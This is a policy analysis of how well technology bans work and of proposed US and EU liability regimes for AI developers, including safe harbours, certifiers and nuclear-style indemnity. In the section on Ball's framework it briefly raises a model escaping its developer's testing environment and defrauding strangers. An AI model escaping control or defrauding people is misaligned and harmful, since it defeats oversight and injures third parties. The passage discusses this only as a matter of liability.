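On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante said the company had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models. According to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, OpenAI then blocked Italian users itself and offered to cooperate. Because the order applied only to OpenAI, anyone who bypassed the block probably broke no law.

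The Garante's order changed the behaviour of a large foreign company within a month. The regulator's *ChatGPT* notice gave OpenAI until April 30 to make changes, and the service returned on April 28 with clearer information about data use and new rights to opt out, DW reported. A Rome court annulled a later fine of €15 million on a procedural point in March 2026, according to PPC Land.

The effect on users is harder to establish. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare 1,786 programmers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They compared the first Monday and Tuesday of the ban with the same days a week earlier. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of a program on a given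 day fell by about 1.2 percentage points, half the usual rate of 2.4%.

The study's summary calls this a 50% fall in output, which is too broad because three wider measures of activity showed no clear change. Among users without an organisation, no measure changed clearly. The drop in releases had disappeared by Wednesday. Releases are so rare that the true fall could plausibly have been anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

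Kreitmeir and Raschky measured evasion by tracking Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and counting connections to Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They used figures from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, VPN searches were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. Many Italians looked for a way round the block, but these figures don't measure how many succeeded.

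The two economists later replaced the study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and found no significant overall change in output. Less experienced programmers produced slightly more for a couple of days, perhaps because they had been losing time to errors in ChatGPT's answers. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much the ban reduced output.

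*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite for beginners. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months. Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban and by 15% among the newest quarter of users, with no clear change among the rest. The longer study period is an advantage because a few days of GitHub activity may be a poor measure of progress on a project that takes weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether someone was active on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much they did.

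Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs made little difference to their results because the loss was about the same in the first week, before many people would have started using one. But the search data suggest that the rush for VPNs began on the first working day. Output was still about 7% lower in the fourth week, which is better evidence that workarounds had not made up for the loss. However, the weekly figures are noisy, and the second and third weeks show little loss.

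Programmers also had legal substitutes. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, kept working, and so did Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. Output fell by about 5% in projects using programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects using other languages. Bonabi and colleagues consider this gap too small to suggest much switching to Copilot, although some switching would produce a smaller drop in the languages it fully supported.

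A study of financial analysts provides more direct evidence that the ban reduced AI use. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used measures designed to detect AI-generated text and found that AI use by analysts in Italy fell during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Mirova, an asset manager, puts the fall in forecast frequency at 29%.

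The effects were stronger among analysts with a technical background, who would have found a VPN easiest to set up. This may be because analysts usually work for banks and brokers, and Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs on their devices and networks. This supports Mollick and prinz's argument that a ban can work by binding companies. Even a cheap and simple workaround may be of little use to someone whose employer enforces such rules and could lose its licence.

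### Countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT

A longer restriction had much less effect on scientists. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and early users needed a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, estimated how much scientists in these countries used it anyway. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release and trained a classifier to distinguish the polished versions from the originals. They then applied the classifier to preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them. By August 2023, it flagged about 22% of abstracts from China and 11% from countries with legal access.

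This doesn't mean that the restriction increased use. Scientists who publish in a second language have more reason to want help with their English. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found use about two percentage points higher where OpenAI barred ChatGPT. But more than 80% of the papers from barred countries came from China, so the gap could reflect something particular to Chinese science. The classifier also detects only wording, such as frequent use of "delve", so it would miss a scientist who used ChatGPT only to write code.

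Even with these weaknesses, the study makes it unlikely that the restriction prevented much use by scientists. Sellers quickly began offering ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and relay servers. Chinese scientists had months to find such a seller, whereas Italians lost the service overnight and got it back four weeks later. A scientist polishing an abstract also needs access only occasionally, and probably has no compliance department monitoring which tools they use.

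### Bans at work

Many employers ban AI tools to prevent staff from disclosing confidential information. Samsung did so in 2023 after employees shared source code and meeting notes with ChatGPT, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner*. Such a ban applies to employees, whom the company can discipline, and does not restrict the supplier.

Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025 and found that 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Gomes cites this survey as evidence of displacement. It shows that evasion is common across companies, but not how many employees within each company use prohibited tools.

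Suppose 100 companies have 1,000 employees each, and 69 of the companies report prohibited use. The survey result is 69% whether one person at each of those companies is responsible (69 of 100,000 employees) or half the staff are (34,500).

The survey also has no figures from before the bans. If 600 people at a company used ChatGPT before a ban and 100 continued afterwards, the ban would have stopped most of them, but the company's security chief could still truthfully report prohibited use.

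Figures for individual employees come closer to measuring volume. Computer Weekly's *How GenAI is breaking traditional cyber security awareness tactics* cites a Gartner survey in which more than 57% of employees used personal AI accounts for work and 36% downloaded or used unapproved tools on work devices. Prohibited use therefore probably extends beyond a few employees. But the survey counts someone who tried a tool once the same as someone who uses it all day, and "unapproved" may only mean that the company never decided whether to allow the tool.

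A company could use its network logs to compare how much text its staff sent to each AI service in the three months before a ban and the three months after. The logs would miss people who switched to their own phones, so the company would also need an anonymous survey. If some departments received an approved chatbot when the ban began and others did not, comparing the two groups would test Gomes's claim that a supervised alternative keeps users where auditors can see them.

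### Bans on DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Garante took similar action against DeepSeek, with much less success than it had with OpenAI. DeepSeek said it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the order did not affect downloaded weights.

DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea. In February 2025, it suspended new downloads of its app there after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns, and it resumed them in late April after changing its privacy terms. People who already had the app could still use it during the suspension. Taiwan, Australia and several American states instead barred DeepSeek from government devices, which the governments could check themselves.

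None of these governments appears to have published figures showing how far use fell. Even a good count of DeepSeek users could mislead about whether the bans worked, because most of them were partly a response to fears about user data going to China. Microsoft and Amazon were offering DeepSeek's R1 model from their own servers within two weeks of its release. A business that moved from DeepSeek's app to Microsoft's version was still using the model, but it no longer sent its data to DeepSeek. Such a switch solves the data problem, although it would not fix a flaw in the model itself.

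### Encryption and pirated films

Until the late 1990s, the United States required a licence to export strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages. It could easily enforce the rule against American software companies, and they mostly obeyed. Netscape, for example, made one version of its web browser for Americans and another with weaker encryption for foreigners. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by the weaker encryption in eight days.

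People who wanted strong encryption could get it anyway. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Customs officials investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. Foreign companies also made their own products. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, though this count doesn't measure how many people used them.

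The government largely gave up these controls in 2000. They had probably helped its agencies read the messages of ordinary foreign users who kept their browser's default encryption, but they did little to stop careful criminals or hostile governments. In 2015, researchers showed that the controls had also left a security hazard, because attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old, weak keys.

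Blocking piracy sites has worked better. British courts have ordered internet providers to block websites that offer films and music illegally. Brett Danaher and other economists measured the effect by tracking the browsing of a panel of internet users. When providers blocked one dominant site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, users mostly moved to other piracy sites or to VPNs. When providers blocked 53 sites in November 2014, visits to those sites fell by about 90%, and total piracy among affected users fell by 22%. Their use of legal subscription services rose by 7% to 12%.

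The difference suggests that a ban has to cover most of the easy alternatives before ordinary users give up. Good legal services also helped, since someone who cannot find a free film can pay a modest fee for Netflix. Bao and colleagues similarly conclude from research on piracy that bans seldom eliminate it but may deter casual users. The effect can also wear off. Adermon and Liang, whom they cite, found that a tougher Swedish copyright law cut internet traffic by 16% in 2009, but that this effect had almost vanished after six months, probably because the authorities rarely enforced the law.

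### Biological weapons and human cloning

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Most seem to have obeyed, and the United States had already renounced its own programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

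The treaty had no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Other governments were suspicious of the Soviet programme but learned its real size mainly from defectors. Few countries were capable of such work and almost everyone found these weapons disgusting, but this was not enough to make the Soviet Union comply.

Private groups have faced a different obstacle, a lack of skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but it had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines. Its lack of skill did more than the law to make the attack fail. Amodei fears that a capable AI model could supply the missing skill.

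Bans on human reproductive cloning, meaning the birth of a genetic copy of an existing person, look like the clearest success. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had created a cloned sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries outlawed the procedure in humans. No one has produced a verified cloned baby since. The company Clonaid said in 2002 that a cloned baby had been born but never provided evidence.

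The bans may be only part of the reason that there are no verified human clones. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts, and a doctor who tried this in humans would probably cause many miscarriages and birth defects. Few people want a clone, and infertile couples have legal options such as in vitro fertilisation. The United States has no federal law against human cloning, yet no verified clone has been born there either. A rule on similar work did fail in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. He had violated Chinese regulations and went to prison, but only after the twins had been born.

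### What predicts compliance

Four features help explain these results: how many suppliers there are, whether outsiders can see a violation, how good the legal substitutes are, and whether people agree that the banned thing is harmful. The table gives rough judgements of each feature and also covers the two activities that proposed AI bans would restrict.

| Activity | Suppliers | Can outsiders see violations? | Legal substitutes | Agreement on harm |
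|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | One | Yes for OpenAI, rarely for users | Fair | Weak |
| Exporting encryption | Hundreds | Rarely | Poor | Weak |
| Piracy sites | Many | Yes for sites, rarely for users | Good | Mixed |
| Biological weapons | A few governments | Rarely | Other weapons | Strong |
| Human cloning | Very few | Usually, after a birth | Good | Strong |
| Large training runs | A few companies | Usually | Existing models | Mixed |
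| Sharing published weights | Anyone with a copy | Rarely | Good for most uses | Mixed |

There are too few cases to tell how much each feature matters on its own. But the Soviet programme suggests that visibility is essential when a government badly wants what a treaty forbids, and the British site blocks suggest that substitutes matter most for casual users, who will usually choose a legal option if it is nearly as easy.

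As with cloning, few organisations can attempt large training runs, and their electricity use makes these runs easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory. But a company that trains the best AI model can make billions, whereas hardly anyone stood to make money from cloning. Governments also fear that a rival will train one in secret, much as Soviet leaders suspected that the Americans had kept their biological weapons programme. Inspectors may find it as hard to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work in the same data centre as to tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine factory. A ban on training therefore has better prospects than the Biological Weapons Convention had, if inspectors can see what the chips are doing.

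Published weights have more in common with encryption. Both are easy to copy and available from foreign developers, and many users need them for defence, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. A ban by one country could repeat the main failure of the encryption controls, when companies that complied gave their customers weaker encryption while determined users got strong encryption elsewhere.

The piracy results are more encouraging for a ban on weights, because they suggest that blocking many download sites and hosts at once could sharply reduce ordinary use. A 22% fall is worthwhile when each illegal download does a little harm, but it would do little to ease Amodei's fear of a single pandemic attacker. Governments would have one advantage over film studios, though, because a copied model, unlike a pirated film, becomes more outdated as defenders get better models.

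## What would a safe harbour offer a compliant developer?

Recent American proposals for a safe harbour differ widely in how much they would protect a compliant developer and how much an injured person would lose.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed that private certifiers licensed by the government should decide which developers deserve protection. Ball now works at OpenAI but was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit promoting a similar California bill, SB 813. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), which would protect developers that publish certain documents about their models. An Illinois state senator applied the same idea to catastrophes in SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety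 Act* (2026).

| Proposal | Who qualifies | What the developer must do | Who checks | Claims it blocks | How the developer loses protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework | Frontier developers that opt in | Meet a certifier's safety and security standards | Private certifiers with a government licence | Tort claims over misuse by other people | Gross negligence, recklessness or deceit; loss of its certificate; loss of the certifier's licence |
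| SB 813 as of March 2025 | Anyone sued over a certified model or application | Take "heightened care" and follow best practices | Private bodies chosen by the state attorney general | Claims for injury or property damage | Intentional misconduct; loss of the certificate before the injury |
| RISE Act | Developers of AI products that licensed professionals use | Publish model documents and describe known failures | Nobody, until someone sues | Claims over errors in professional work | Recklessness or wilful misconduct; late updates |
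| SB 3444 | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations or $100 million of compute | Publish a safety protocol and a test report, and follow the protocol until release | Nobody, until someone sues | Claims over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly |

In the cold-storage accident described earlier, a model misread a sensor and spoiled $10 million of a hospital's vaccines. Of these four proposals, only SB 813 would have protected the developer. Ball's safe harbour would not have applied because nobody misused the model. The RISE Act would not have applied because a storage company is not a licensed professional, and SB 3444 would not have applied because the loss was a hundredth of the minimum it covers.

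The results would be different if criminals used the model to make a biological weapon that killed 200 people. Ball's framework, SB 813 and SB 3444 could all protect a developer whose carelessness had helped the criminals, although Ball's would not cover gross negligence. The RISE Act would not affect claims by the victims' families.

### Certifiers licensed by the government

Under Ball's framework, a legislature would create a commission that could license private certifiers. The commission would include both officials with AI expertise and outside members such as academics. It would judge applicants on technical and legal competence and on independence from the industry. Each certifier would then write its own safety and security standards.

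A developer could choose a certifier, show that it met the standards and submit to an annual audit. While it held a certificate, it would not be liable in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The certifier could withdraw the certificate if the developer stopped complying. The commission would periodically audit the certifiers and decide whether to renew their licences.

The safe harbour would mainly excuse ordinary carelessness, because it would not cover developers who were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would not affect claims under statutes such as those on civil rights or consumer protection. Developers would also remain liable for harm from their own use of a model. Ball thinks OpenAI should probably be liable, for example, if a model escapes from the company's testing environment and defrauds strangers. Hugging Face could therefore still have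 sued OpenAI over the break-in of July 2026.

Ball singles out misuse because AI resembles a telephone or electricity network, and a person defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company. Courts usually limit negligence claims to harm the defendant could reasonably have foreseen, but people can use intelligence for almost anything, so Ball doubts that this limit would exclude many claims. Ball also worries that judges and juries without technical knowledge would set the first safety standards, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

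The comparison with telephones is weaker for closed models. A phone company only carries the fraudster's words, whereas a closed model may write them, and its developer can refuse the request. Ball expects that courts would in effect hold developers of open-weight models liable however careful they had been, because a claimant could always argue that a closed release would have been safer. If so, this would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to publish weights in the United States.

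Ball wants several certifiers to compete, so that they keep their costs down and try different methods, such as using AI agents to monitor compliance. Some might specialise in open-weight models. But developers may choose the most lenient certifier, which gives certifiers that need customers a reason to be lenient. Ball's main safeguard is to let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. Careful companies would then avoid certifiers with poor reputations, because another customer's accident could lead to the certifier losing its licence and leave them exposed to lawsuits.

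This safeguard works only if companies believe the commission would use it. If the largest developers all had the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong, so the commission would come under heavy pressure to find a milder penalty. A lax certifier could also collect fees for years before a model it had approved caused a disaster. Ball's suggested rules on conflicts of interest, which include a limit on how many of a certifier's staff come from the industry and a requirement to sell shares in AI companies, could help before that happens.

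Ball also describes weaker forms of protection. Full protection might cover only incidents below a set size, such as $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. For larger incidents, the developer would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. A legislature could also replace the full safe harbour with the same presumption for every tort claim. Victims would keep more of their rights, but Ball concedes that some developers might not join.

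### How California's bill lost its shield

SB 813, written by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney and sponsored by Fathom, was at first much more generous to companies than Ball's framework. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the March 2025 version made certification a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage unless the defendant had acted intentionally. The defence covered both malfunctions and misuse of a model, and it protected companies that deployed the model as well as its developer.

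In a hypothetical case in the committee's analysis, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold either the company or the developer liable. According to the analysis, deployers would also have a reason not to look for faults, since knowing about one might make a later accident seem intentional.

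The bill's controls on certifiers were weak too. The attorney general would have to appoint at least one certifier, and each applicant would audit its own independence from the industry. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed the bill. So did industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, even though AI companies stood to gain near-total immunity. The Chamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the attorney general's office was the wrong body to judge technical questions. TechNet preferred to rely on existing standards organisations. The committee listed only Fathom and 21 individuals as supporters.

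This opposition is some evidence that legal protection alone will not persuade companies to accept oversight. The evidence isn't strong, because these groups represent many companies that will never train a frontier model, and they objected mainly to how the scheme would work.

McNerney agreed to weaken the shield, and the committee approved the bill 10–0. The amended bill protected only developers, and it replaced near-total immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care, a modest advantage in court. A claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. In the vaccine case, the developer's own test results would probably have been enough.

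The bill stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring it back with a different type of legal protection. By July 2026 the bill contained neither the presumption nor any other legal protection. It would have created a state commission to write standards for AI auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). AI safety groups now supported it, and technology trade associations still opposed it.

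SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, without the commission. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys of California told the Senate committee in 2025 that courts could already weigh such evidence, so the law changes little for a developer in court.

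The law also addresses the risk of lenient certifiers. A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. A company that dislikes its assessment can still hire a different organisation the next year, though it has less to gain now that no legal protection is at stake.

Other states have adopted parts of the idea. Fathom (2026) announced in April that Virginia had ordered a legislative commission to evaluate a framework for verification organisations. Connecticut's legislature later passed HB 5222, which sets up a voluntary framework. Fathom describes its benefit as consumer and business confidence in AI products. Ohio legislators introduced *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations*, a bill to license verification organisations. Verification has therefore spread more easily than the legal protection originally meant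 to attract developers to it.

### Immunity in return for publishing documents

The RISE Act and SB 3444 do not use certifiers. A developer would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions, and a court would consider the question only after someone had been harmed.

The RISE Act would apply when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client. Before deploying the product, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification. The model card describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including those users don't normally see. The developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to tell professionals clearly how the product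 is known to fail.

This makes sense when the documents give the professional information they can act on. Suppose an AI tool often misses small tumours in one type of scan, and the developer discloses this. A radiologist who relies on it for those scans has ignored a clear warning, and the patient can sue the radiologist. But the developer's immunity would not depend on anyone else being at fault. If the radiologist used the tool sensibly and it still missed the tumour, the patient might have nobody to sue. The bill's definition of an error includes false outputs that a reasonable developer could foresee causing harm, so the immunity would excuse some mistakes that negligence law is meant to prevent.

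Under the bill, a developer that discovered a serious new kind of failure would have 30 days to update its documents. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity only for later harm caused by the delay. A patient injured by the tool on the tenth day would probably have no claim against the developer, unless the developer had been reckless in staying silent. How rigorous a model card must be also depends partly on what other developers publish, so the requirement would be weaker if they all published very little. Congress has not enacted the bill, which was to take effect on December 1, 2025.

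SB 3444 would have protected developers from claims over "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model doing something, largely on its own, that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would escape liability if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a protocol and a report. The protocol had to explain how the developer tested for such dangers and what it did about them, and the developer had to follow it until release. The report had to summarise the test results for that model.

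Publishing these documents would not necessarily have made a model safer. The bill set no limit on acceptable risk. A developer had to state whether it used outside testers but did not have to use any, and it could redact proprietary information. Publication can still help, because researchers can criticise a weak protocol. A court can also find recklessness more easily if a company reports a danger and releases the model anyway, but this gives the company a reason to write its reports cautiously.

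The bill offered other ways to qualify. A developer with a similar protocol could agree to be bound by the safety requirements in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or sign an agreement that let a US federal agency test its models. Compliance with another state's similar law would count too. A developer could skip the two documents for a model that it didn't expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

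None of these routes required a model to pass a test. The first two were also loosely worded. Read literally, they would treat the developer as having met every condition in the main clause, including the one about recklessness. A defence lawyer would have every reason to argue for that reading, though a judge would probably reject it.

SB 3444 also treated large disasters more leniently than smaller ones. A developer whose carelessness contributed to an attack that caused $900 million in damage and few casualties could owe the full amount. The same developer could owe nothing if the damage came to $1.1 billion, so its lawyers might argue that the attack had done more damage than the victims claimed. Under Ball's variant, protection instead weakens or ends once the harm passes $500 million.

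OpenAI supported SB 3444 and was one of the few companies whose models were large enough to qualify. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* called OpenAI's support a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills, and reported that critics considered the measure unusually permissive. The bill started in the Illinois Senate's Assignments Committee in February. The Senate extended its committee deadline three times, then sent it back to Assignments on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

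### Illinois required audits without offering a shield

At about the same time, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires safety measures and offers no immunity in return. It became law in July and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

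Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Independent auditors must also examine each developer every year from 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this delay gives auditors about a year and a half to build their expertise. It also notes that advocates had failed to get an audit requirement into the earlier laws in California and New York.

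McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that only state authorities can enforce SB 315, and private citizens have no right to sue over violations. This does not give developers immunity. The families in the biological weapon example could not sue over the skipped audit itself, but they could still sue for negligence and use the skipped audit as evidence of carelessness. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove recklessness or show that the developer had failed to meet the other conditions.

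The two Illinois bills also bear on whether governments need to offer legal protection to get audits. The developers that SB 315 covers have offices, customers and large revenues, so a state can order them to comply. Some may welcome such an order. The California Assembly committee's analysis quotes a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, which called for compulsory independent evaluation of advanced models. A company may find a compulsory rule easier to accept than a voluntary one because its competitors have to bear the same costs. Offering protection makes more sense when a government wants to attract developers it cannot compel, or when a legislature is unwilling to pass a mandate.

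### Where compliance already carries legal weight

Texas already offers a limited defence for companies that follow a recognised risk framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intention of doing certain harmful things, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully.

A company can defend itself under the act if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework, such as the generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Discovering the violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, can also support a defence. The company is not liable if somebody else used its system in a forbidden way, which resembles the protection Ball proposed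 for misuse.

The Texas defence works only against penalties under the act. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and normally has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. An injured person can still sue the company for negligence, whatever framework it followed. The defence therefore gives a business good reason to keep records and test its systems, but very little protection from the lawsuits that SB 813 and SB 3444 were meant to block.

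The EU's AI Act gives developers who follow an approved technical standard a presumption that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers, known as a presumption of conformity. Official European standards bodies write the standards, and the EU publishes the approved ones in its Official Journal. Until there is a standard for general-purpose models, their developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. They can also comply another way, but then have to persuade regulators that their method is good enough. Following a standard or the code makes compliance more predictable, which may matter a lot to a company facing large fines.

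The presumption does not stop an injured person from suing. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered, the court presumes that it was defective. The court does not presume that a product is free of defects because its maker followed every rule, although it can take compliance into account. Signing the European code would therefore have helped a developer gain immunity in Illinois, but it does not provide immunity in Europe.

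The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gives away a modified model may therefore avoid liability under the directive without meeting any safety standard. A company that builds the same model into a product it sells is still liable for defects.

### Would Congress block lawsuits or only state rules?

Federal law can override state law, which is known as preemption. AI companies often want Congress to preempt state AI laws because they would rather follow one national set of rules than fifty different ones. But some of the federal proposals of 2026 would stop states from requiring audits without stopping residents from suing.

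In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. That would probably block California's SB 27, the bill to limit how much compute developers use for frontier research. But the draft expressly keeps common-law remedies, which include negligence claims, so the hospital with the spoiled vaccines could still sue.

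The draft does contain a liability shield, but it protects the verification organisations rather than developers. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that these organisations would audit large developers twice a year. Without protection, few auditors might be willing to assess a model that could contribute to a catastrophe, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt them. But a protected auditor would have less to fear from approving a dangerous model, so keeping standards high would depend mostly on the threat of losing its licence.

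Obernolte and Trahan followed this in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would also require very large developers to undergo continuing assessments by licensed verification organisations. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would preempt new state requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but leave states their powers over consumer protection and the protection of minors. The preemption would mainly restrict state regulators. However, a developer might argue in court that a new duty of care was a new state requirement, so the bill's exact wording could matter to victims.

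The FRONTIER Act would also protect developers from sudden federal orders such as the one that made Anthropic withdraw Fable. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. After the events of June, some developers may value this limit more than protection from lawsuits. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

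Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill in March that would increase developers' exposure to lawsuits. The bill would create federal claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). It would leave generally applicable state law in place, including common law. Developers that refused to take part in federal safety evaluations could face fines of at least $1 million a day.

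The White House's own recommendations to Congress, published that month, could block some lawsuits. They call for states not to penalise developers when someone else uses a model unlawfully. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the plan would shield developers from lawsuits, but the law firm Alston & Bird was less sure what the White House intended. "Penalise" could mean only fines and other punishments that a state imposes, or it could also cover damages that a state court awards to a victim.

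If Congress adopted the broader meaning, developers would get much of the protection that Ball's framework offers for misuse. The recommendation does not require developers to pass an audit for that protection, so they would have little reason to seek a certificate to get it.

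## Who pays under an indemnity?

Unlike immunity, an indemnity still lets the victim claim damages, but someone else pays all or part of what the developer owes. Depending on the scheme, that may be an insurer, rival developers, investors or taxpayers. Most proposals for AI borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for accidents at American nuclear plants.

### The nuclear model

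In the 1950s, insurers would cover a nuclear plant for no more than $60 million. Power companies and their suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry unless it limited their liability. Congress made operators buy the available insurance, promised up to $500 million of public money on top, and capped their liability at the sum of the two (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 2021).

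The arrangement for large reactors now relies mainly on the industry's own money. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, which cost the average site about $1.5 million in 2025. If an accident causes more damage than that insurance covers, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, these payments could add $15.0 billion.

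A 5% surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion, the nuclear industry's limit for one accident according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Above that limit, Congress decides whether to give victims more, and the act does not specify where that money would come from.

Reactor owners owe their shares only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years. If an owner fails to pay, *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations lets the government pay on its behalf, place a claim on its property and suspend its licence.

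In return for the cap, operators must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so claimants have to prove only their injury or damage, its cost and the link to the radiation. But claimants have few other sources of money, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

Congress meant the government's share to shrink as private coverage grew. By November 1982, insurance and the owners' shared payments together exceeded the original $560 million, and the federal indemnity for large reactors effectively ended. The government still indemnifies some small reactors and the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. It covers those contractors' entire liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident, but can fine them for breaking safety rules.

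No accident has yet cost the public more than the first layer of insurance covers. Between 1957 and 2018, nuclear insurers paid about $522 million in losses and expenses over 243 alleged incidents. About $71 million of this was for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Adjusters quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

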